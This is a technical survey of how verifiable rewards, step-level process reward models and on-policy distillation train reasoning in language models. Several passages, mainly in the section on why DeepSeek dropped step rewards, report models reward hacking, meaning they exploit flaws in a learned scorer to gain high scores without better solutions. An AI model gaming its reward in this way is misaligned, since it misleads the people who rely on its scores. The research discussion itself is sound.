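When every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Cai and colleagues point out that the model therefore gets no signal from problems just beyond its ability, from which it could learn the most. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the probability that a group has both successes and failures is $1-(1-p)^8-p^8$.

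| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success | Groups with both successes and failures | Average information per verdict, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 57% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 30% | 94% | 94% | 0.88 bits |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1 bit |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |

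If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem, only one in 13 groups of eight attempts will include a success it can learn from. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the average in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the model writes about a million tokens for each useful group. Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but the model would need 284 attempts to reach a 94% chance of one. With a 30% success rate, it would need only eight.

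Even small experiments can generate a lot of text. To compare several algorithms, Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt, so a single step could require 8.4 million tokens. The run on the sail problem also used 1,024 attempts per step, with a limit of 3,072 tokens each, so its 2,000 steps could use up to 6.3 billion tokens on one algebra question. The three-week extension of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 16,000 times as much processor time as the fine-tuning behind s1.

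### How much a verdict can tell the model

A pass/fail verdict can carry at most one bit of information, and it carries less when the result is easy to predict. For a success probability of $p$, the average is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the last column of the table above. At 1%, a success is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but 99 verdicts in 100 are failures worth about 0.014 bits each, and the average comes to 0.08. In a demonstration, every token to which the student gave a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits by the same measure. A long solution may contain dozens of such tokens, although many of those bits concern wording and have nothing to do with the mathematics.

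This bound limits how much a model can learn from being told whether its final answers are right. Suppose a task depends on 1,000 bits of arbitrary facts that the model lacks, such as the meanings of invented words. If 1% of its attempts succeed, the model would need at least about 12,000 attempts to learn these facts from right-or-wrong verdicts alone. Real training would need more, because it wastes much of the information in each verdict.

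The bound does not limit how much a model's behaviour can change, because one bit is enough to choose between two elaborate ways of working if the model already has both. The bound also doesn't rule out new abilities. Programs that learned Go by playing against themselves became stronger than any human player, although they received only the rules and the results of their games, which follow from the rules. With enough computation, a program can gain skill through practice while receiving very little outside information.

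The sail problem is an extreme case. All two million verdicts came from comparing attempts with the same recorded answer, so together they could provide no information beyond that answer. The model already gave 12.8 in 6% of its attempts, so identifying it as the recorded answer provided about four bits of information. The choice of this problem from a pool of 1,209 added at most ten more. Fourteen bits can convey very little mathematics, yet the model's score on MATH500 doubled. The gain must therefore have come from what was already in the model or from practice on its own attempts.

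### What one problem can do

Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the one-problem experiment with other models and compared it with training on the full pool. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
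| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on one problem works nearly as well as training on 1,209 for the Qwen models with extra pretraining on mathematics. Training on all 1,209 works noticeably better for the ordinary Qwen model and for the one that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model gains little from either.

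The smaller Qwen-Math model solved the sail problem almost every time before step 100. After that, the verdicts gave it almost no information to learn from, but its test average rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. At step 1,860, its attempts at the sail problem mixed a correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems were still readable, and 74% of those on MATH500 were right.

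Several controls suggest that most of the gain did not depend on the answer key. When the researchers recorded the answer as 929725, which the model had practically no chance of giving, its MATH500 score still reached 64.4%. It reached 63.4% after 20 steps with no reward, only a term that encourages varied token choices. Both scores are close to the 65.4% from rewarding any readable answer. When the researchers recorded the answer as 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, the score reached only 57.0%.

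Part of the gain also didn't require training. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.0% of MATH500 without the sail problem, 75.4% with it in the prompt as a worked example, and 79.2% after RLVR on it. Adding the example to the prompt raised the smaller model's score from 36.0% to 59.0%, well short of what training achieved.

Later studies agree that how well this works depends on the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one problem was effective only where the model was already suited to the task. A Llama model improved substantially on some kinds of logic puzzle, so the result is not specific to Qwen. According to *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can improve reasoning more than training on datasets of thousands, even in subjects far from mathematics.

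### Random rewards and leaked tests

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which even random rewards, which had nothing to do with the answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Random rewards should average out, because an attempt is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, whatever it contains. One proposed explanation for the gains is that clipping upsets this balance. With $\delta$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. No probability can reach 1.08, so clipping would limit only the downward pushes. Likely tokens would then become more likely, strengthening the model's existing habits, such as solving mathematics problems by writing code.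 Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's choices are.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that the gains from random rewards came mainly from memorised problems. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

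Leaked tests also weaken the evidence from the one-problem result, but some gain remains on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released. Training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's score on that contest from 4.6% to 7.1%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 8.3%. These gains are far smaller than the one on MATH500, although the contest is also much harder. If part of the MATH500 gain comes from recall, that part is still elicitation, but of memorized answers rather than reasoning.

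### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

Yue and colleagues made the best-known argument that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. They took models that various groups had trained with RLVR, gave each model and its starting model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, and compared their pass@k scores. For $N$ problems with success rates $p_1$ to $p_N$, the expected score is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

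The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the starting 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for code and visual problems.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to about 48% while pass@256 falls to about 51%. Yue and colleagues found that, after training, a Qwen model had more problems that it solved nearly every time and more that it never solved. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training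 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as pass@256 fell.

They tested some of the obvious objections. A model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning, so they read the successful attempts at the hardest school-level problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also made the trained model's outputs as random as the starting model's, which closed only part of the gap. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its own starting model at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

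The clearest numbers on this side come from Du, Tang and colleagues (2026). In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, they identified 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with its most probable response but right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder problems.

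Du and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changed the internal features of another small Qwen model. The features it strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When the researchers added those features to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning, the share of answers that were both right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

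Longer training had a different effect, raising accuracy measured regardless of format from 0.300 to 0.408 after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. However, because this is a single-attempt score, it shows that the model became more reliable, but not whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### A few words that make the difference

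A base model can refuse a harmful request when given the opening words of an apology, and the right opening can also improve its reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. Starting with a full stop and two line breaks, then "Okay", raised Olmo-3-7B's MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

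Reinforcement learning seems to find these openings. In training runs on mathematics problems, the probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58. The trained and untrained models differed most at the first two tokens and afterwards mostly made similar next-token predictions. Length alone does not explain the gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long that scored worse than those with no fixed opening.

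The openings work because of the text the model trained on earlier. "Okay" begins 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. When they made the model begin with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% after mid-training on the unedited data. The mid-training examples had evidently taught the model to associate an arbitrary word with a way of working through problems, and reinforcement learning then makes the model use that word.

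A good opening is not enough to solve harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its RLVR-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. At each token, they compared the models' top choices and could replace one with the other.

| How Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its answers | Solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Without help | 10.0% |
| First word fixed as "Alright" | 13.2% |
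| Same opening, and its own top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| The trained model on its own | 19.3% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Taking just the opening word from the trained model recovered 35%. This is good evidence that most of the text in a successful answer is what the base model would normally write. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 choices per answer, each of which changed what the base model wrote next. Making that many choices well is hard to distinguish from having a skill, even if the base model gave some probability to each one.

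The mixture of the two models also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%). So a model can make better choices without the drop in variety seen after RLVR.

### Evidence for new abilities

A model can learn to solve long problems by becoming more reliable at the individual steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented systems of symbols and rules that could not have appeared in pretraining data. They trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chain two to five operations. The success rate on the chained problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

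They illustrate the effect with a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem in $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of its attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 16.8% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues count this as a new ability, because they treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. The untrained model would usually fail all 128. With 1,000 attempts, it would have a 91% chance of at least one success, and Yue and colleagues would probably count the problem as already solvable.

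In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. In one earlier experiment that Qu describes, models first learned two functions separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one to the result of the other. If the model lacks the component skills, it needs other training first.

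Qu's tests on artificial tasks with three small models show that the middle case can easily fail. Some models could perform every component reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. Reinforcement learning worked well after a modest number of demonstrations of how to combine the components. This fits with the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, who avoided the problem by rewarding single operations, at which the model often succeeded from the start.

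A few demonstrations can serve the same purpose in ordinary mathematics. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those that a model solved rarely or never. They picked ten problems of each kind, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The method extends what a model can solve, but the gain can't be credited to final-answer rewards alone, because the teacher supplied solutions to problems on which those rewards fail.

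Agents that use tools may have more room to gain new abilities, since they can use what they find along the way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. One copy learned from 200 demonstrations, and the other learned by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, making 16,000 attempts in total. They counted how many of 100 test questions each copy could answer at least once in 64 attempts.

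| Test questions | Before training | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the questions with dependent searches, reinforcement learning gained five and lost one. Zhai and colleagues take this as the first demonstration that it can expand what an agent can do, but the numbers are too small to support this claim. If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The copy that learned from demonstrations also gained five mathematics questions, although neither copy had trained on mathematics. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine of the dependent-search questions could be solved only by the copy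 trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the copy trained on demonstrations. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

### What repeated sampling can prove

A success within k attempts shows that a model could produce the answer before training, and anyone can calculate how much computation that took. Failures are weaker evidence, because even if 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Language models give every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts almost any solution would eventually appear, and no training could count as adding one. In practice, sampling settings can make some solutions impossible however many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability.

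But lucky guesses can make a model look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues' checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the school-level results. They have much less evidence on the hardest AIME problems, where they could judge only six problems for each model. They found sound reasoning for five of the six with the starting model and four of the six with the trained one. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the results on code, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance.

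Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the right attempt. In the example from Wang, Li and colleagues, the untrained model needs about 412 attempts for each success and the trained model about six. Someone with a reliable checker could use either model, but would have to generate and check far more attempts with the untrained one. Without a reliable checker, they could not use the untrained model's correct answer, because they could not tell it from the roughly 411 wrong ones.

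## Scoring each step of a solution

Scoring each step of a solution gives a model more detailed feedback during training than a single verdict on the whole solution, and it also helps pick out the right attempt among many wrong ones. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI studied this approach closely in 2022 and 2023, before RLVR became the usual way to train reasoning models. Since then, researchers have mostly disagreed about whether the extra detail is worth the resources it requires.

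### Ten steps and one mistake

Suppose a model attempts a problem in ten steps. The first six are sound, step seven contains a sign error, and the last three build on the error, so the final answer is wrong. If two of the eight attempts in its GRPO group are right, every token of this attempt gets an advantage of about −0.58. Training then penalizes the six sound steps as heavily as the sign error. Working out which parts of an attempt caused it to fail is the credit assignment problem, and outcome supervision can solve it only by comparing many attempts, some with the error and some without.

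With process supervision, each step has its own label. A simple training rule might give +1 for each right step and −1 for the first wrong one, which makes the first six steps more probable and the sign error less probable. The last three steps are harder to judge, since each may follow correctly from the wrong line before it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted every step after the first major mistake as wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did not label the steps after the first mistake.

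Step labels locate the mistake in a wrong solution, but they add nothing to the verdict when the answer and the reasoning are both right. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, its location provides $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, of information. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the final verdict alone provides 0.08 bits on average, so the verdict and location together provide about 40 times as much. Step labels also let the model learn from a group in which all eight attempts fail.

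### How a process reward model works

People can't label every step of the millions of attempts in a training run, so researchers train a second model to predict the labels people would give. This process reward model is a language model that reads a problem and a solution with one step per line, and after each line predicts a single token that means "right" or "wrong". It is trained with the standard next-token loss. Researchers usually compare it with an outcome reward model, which learns from a single label for the final result and predicts whether the whole solution will turn out right.

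To compare solutions, the step scores have to become one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is right, according to the reward model, and $S$ estimates the probability that all $n$ steps are right. Ten steps with scores of 0.98 give a solution score of 0.82. If step seven scores 0.10 instead, the solution score falls to 0.08. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67. Using the lowest step score as the solution score avoids this, but the choice hardly mattered in the paper's tests, where the product gave 78.2% accuracy and the minimum 77.6%.

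The simplest use of the scores is to rank solutions. A generator model writes many solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which requires no change to the generator. A variant adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The scores can also train the generator, either as rewards in reinforcement learning or by selecting attempts for it to imitate. Uesato and colleagues used selection, with the generator proposing 96 candidates for each step, the process reward model choosing the best, and the generator continuing from there. They then fine-tuned the generator on the finished solutions and repeated the cycle.

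### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using GSM8K's school maths word problems and a base model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often people found at least one faulty step. They counted SFT on human-written solutions as process supervision. For their purest form of outcome supervision, they started with a base model given five examples in its prompt, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own attempts that reached the right answer.

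| Training | How they chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
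| Human solutions, then training with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then training with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The paper's best-known result comes from the first two rows. Final answers were about equally accurate, but with outcome supervision, more of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. In one example, the model reached the correct number of face masks using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome supervision required one to four tokens of human supervision per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

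The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, since they come from 200 problems per model. The 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a fault. The difference between 12.4% and 4.4% is in the same direction, though, and is proportionally larger.

Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's predictions at each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final verdicts it was trained on 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer and checking it. This would explain why ranking with final verdicts improved the reasoning nearly as much as ranking with human step labels. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step seldom leads to a right answer.

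The comparison between the two reward models was also uneven. The process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, but its training started from the finished outcome reward model, so it had already learned from hundreds of thousands of labels on final answers.

### 800,000 human labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and much more labelling. They built their solution generator from the base version of GPT-4, after training it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Labellers marked each step of its solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have steered them towards one method. Before starting, labellers had to agree with the researchers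 on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers mostly chose to label solutions with wrong answers that their current reward model scored highly, since each must contain a mistake that the model had missed. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are right. In a smaller experiment, labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones.

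The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems (the set later studies call MATH500), and the process reward model picked one solution per problem. Its pick was right 78.2% of the time. The researchers also tested recent school and competition exams, which could not have been in the base model's pretraining data, using 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
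|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome model on about ten times as many. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model instead of people to label training data for much smaller reward models. They trained three sets of these small models on the same solutions. One set used the large model's labels for each step, another used its label for the whole solution, and the third used a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than the answer check, which counts a solution as correct even if it reaches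 the right answer by bad reasoning.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that the amount of labelling explains why its result differs from that of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. In its experiments, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of labels on final answers, which is roughly the comparison the DeepMind study made.

The study's main limit is that the generator never learned from the step scores. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which could suggest that the problem-solver had improved. In the paper, only the reward model learned from the labels, and the 78.2% depends on generating 1,860 solutions to each problem for the reward model to choose from. In one of the paper's featured problems, the generator simplified a trigonometric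 expression correctly in about 0.1% of attempts. That rate would yield perhaps two correct solutions among the 1,860, and the reward model ranked one of them first. The experiment shows that step labels produce a better checker, but it did not test whether they also produce a better problem-solver.

### Labels from sampled continuations

PRM800K was expensive, and harder subjects need labellers with rarer expertise. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main substitute, which earlier projects such as Math-Shepherd introduced. To judge a step, the model starts from that point and finishes the solution several times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the label:

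$$\hat{V}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{continuation } k \text{ from step } t \text{ is right}]$$

If five of eight continuations succeed after step six and none after step seven, the mistake is probably in step seven. Finding it this way requires only the recorded answer and computing time. Running eight continuations after each of the first nine steps would take 72 in total. A binary search would find this mistake with 24, by checking after steps five, seven and six.

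*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a divide-and-conquer search of this kind to produce more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. When a reward model trained on these labels weighted the votes of many attempts, Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, and Gemma2 27B's rose from 42.3% to 58.2%. Some of this gain probably comes from voting, which doesn't need a reward model. In the DeepMind experiments, an unweighted vote among 96 attempts cut the SFT model's error rate from 41.1% to 22.3%.

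Sampled labels measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually corrects it later, and a sound step gets a bad one if the rest of the problem is too hard. If the model has a 10% chance of success from a sound step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time. The labels are therefore least reliable on the hard problems where final verdicts are also least informative.

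Rewarding the chance of success directly would also give the model a high reward for useless steps when success is already likely. For example, a step that merely restates the question leaves the chance unchanged. Rewarding progress, the change in the chance from one step to the next, avoids this. The table applies both rewards to the ten-step solution, using invented chances.

| Step | Final verdict | Human step label | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
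|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40% | |
| 1 to 3 | Wrong | Right | 40% | 0 |
| 4, a useful substitution | Wrong | Right | 60% | +20 points |
| 5 and 6 | Wrong | Right | 60% | 0 |
| 7, the sign error | Wrong | Wrong | 5% | −55 points |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | None | 5% | 0 |
| 10, the final answer | Wrong | None | 0% | −5 points |

The progress column adds up to −40 points, the difference between the final chance and the initial one. The intermediate values cancel in any such sum, so extra steps can't raise the total. Progress also shows that step four is more valuable than the routine steps around it, which a right-or-wrong label can't do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that progress can serve as an optimal step reward whichever model writes the continuations, whereas rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to worse results. The proof assumes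 exact chances, but eight continuations give only rough estimates.

### Verifiers that reason, and programs that check

A process reward model that labels each step with a single token can do very little computation to check a difficult one. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a newer kind, which writes out its reasons before giving each label and so also identifies the error. The paper applies this to models that look up documents while they reason, so the verifier must judge both whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. Writing reasons makes each label slower and more expensive to produce, but there is some evidence that it helps. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually fail on mathematics harder than the GSM8K and MATH problems they are typically trained on,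 and that they did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

A program can check a step that has a precise form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes breaking a task into operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can test each operation against its declaration. No one has to label steps or train a judge. But the check covers only what the declaration specifies, so a bad step can pass if its output has the right type.

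### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger model can give even denser feedback by scoring the student's own attempts token by token, a method usually called on-policy distillation. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

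where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. At the sign error, suppose the student gave the wrong sign a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward is −3.4. On an ordinary token with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, it is +0.12. The tokens after the error may score close to zero, because the teacher also reads the wrong line and may agree about what follows from it. Most of the blame therefore falls on the mistake, without anyone having defined a step.

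This method gives a 10,000-token attempt 10,000 scores, whereas RLVR would give it one. SFT on the teacher's solutions also provides a target for every token, but it introduces exposure bias, which training on the student's own attempts removes.

The method needs a better model to learn from, and access to that model's probabilities as well as its text. It also rewards the student for matching the teacher rather than for being right. Averaged over the student's possible choices, the reward is zero where the two models agree exactly and negative everywhere else, so a student that found a better method than its teacher's would lose reward for using it. Sun and colleagues found that students fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions inherited its unhelpful habits, and token scores from a teacher give the student no incentive to drop them.

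### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from its report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the generator learns to get high scores without producing better solutions. The judge then needs retraining.

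Steps are harder to define in long, exploratory reasoning. A school solution has a few lines, each either right or wrong. A long attempt by a reasoning model contains guesses, abandoned approaches and checks, and a wrong guess that the model tests and rejects may be a good step. The human labels in PRM800K end at the first mistake, so they would not cover anything a model did to recover from it.

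Other papers support the argument about gaming, although much of the evidence is indirect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the problem with a different judge, a reward model for helpfulness. The generator's answers scored well, but its performance on complex reasoning could decline. *VeriGate* (2026) cites studies in which models trained directly on step scores exploited systematic flaws in the scorer. Flaws are easy to find even in the best scorers. Lightman and colleagues show their scorer approving a solution that counted five ways for two people to end up with matching bags of coloured balls, when there were ten.

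Training can exploit such flaws more than ranking can. Picking the best of 1,860 attempts can make any kind of attempt at most 1,860 times as common. If one attempt in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer, the chosen solution will be of that kind less than 0.2% of the time. Training has no such limit, because it raises the probability of whatever scored well and then samples again. The 78.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well the same reward model would have worked for training.

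Limited training on step scores can still be safe. When Uesato and colleagues trained with their process reward model for up to five rounds, final-answer errors fell and reasoning errors remained rare. But the results were no better than with the outcome reward model, so the human step labels brought no measurable benefit in training.

DeepSeek used more computing time instead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training the first-stage model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took about 198 hours on 512 processors, or roughly 101,000 processor-hours.

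### What final verdicts can teach in principle

Jia and colleagues argue that any advantage of step labels comes from weak algorithms rather than from the information in the labels. Their proof covers learning from a fixed set of attempts, where each attempt's total score is the sum of hidden step scores. A learner can then work out the hidden scores much as one solves simultaneous equations. For example, if each step scores between 0 and 1 and an attempt with steps A and B totals 2, then A and B must each score 1. If another attempt with steps A and C totals 1, then C must score 0.

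The data must contain each step of a good solution reasonably often, but needn't contain the whole solution. With ten steps and two equally likely choices at each, each correct step appears in half the attempts, while a fully correct solution appears in only one in 1,024. When the data meets this condition, the proof shows that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision only by a factor that grows as some power of the number of steps.

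*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out how large that factor is. For $H$ steps and a permitted shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in the total score, learning from totals takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, compared with a known minimum of about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when every step has a score. The difference is a factor of $H$, so a ten-step solution takes roughly ten times as many attempts to learn from totals.

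Mathematics, however, is closer to another case that Ren and Xie analyse, in which an attempt succeeds only if every step is correct. The equations no longer help here, because a failure with steps A and C shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need about $2^H$ attempts for a solution with $H$ steps. By their bound, getting within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible success rate can take at least 256 attempts for ten steps and 268 million for thirty.

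This worst case assumes a fixed dataset in which the choice at each step is little better than a coin toss. A pretrained model starts with much better odds. If it gets 95% of steps right, nearly every group of eight attempts at a twenty-step problem contains both successes and failures to compare. RLVR also generates new attempts as the model improves, so successes become more common during training. Whether a model needs step labels therefore depends partly on the ability it gained in earlier training. Final verdicts train it efficiently if it can nearly do the task already, but they are close to useless if it has to guess at every step.

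### Step scores in 2026

Published recipes for training general reasoning models, such as those for DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3, now rely mainly on final verdicts. The leading companies reveal little about how they reward reasoning, so their practice may differ. Research on step scores has moved towards tasks where a final check is missing or comes too late. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge each step of a biological laboratory protocol, identify the type of error, and give a verdict on the whole protocol. For agents, whether a single action was correct is often unclear, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. Such methods merge final verdicts with step scores by using the verdicts to label the steps.

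This fits a rule proposed by Uesato and colleagues in 2022: use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks, such as giving lessons. A pupil needs correct steps as well as a correct answer, and training a model only on answers does not reward it for correct steps.

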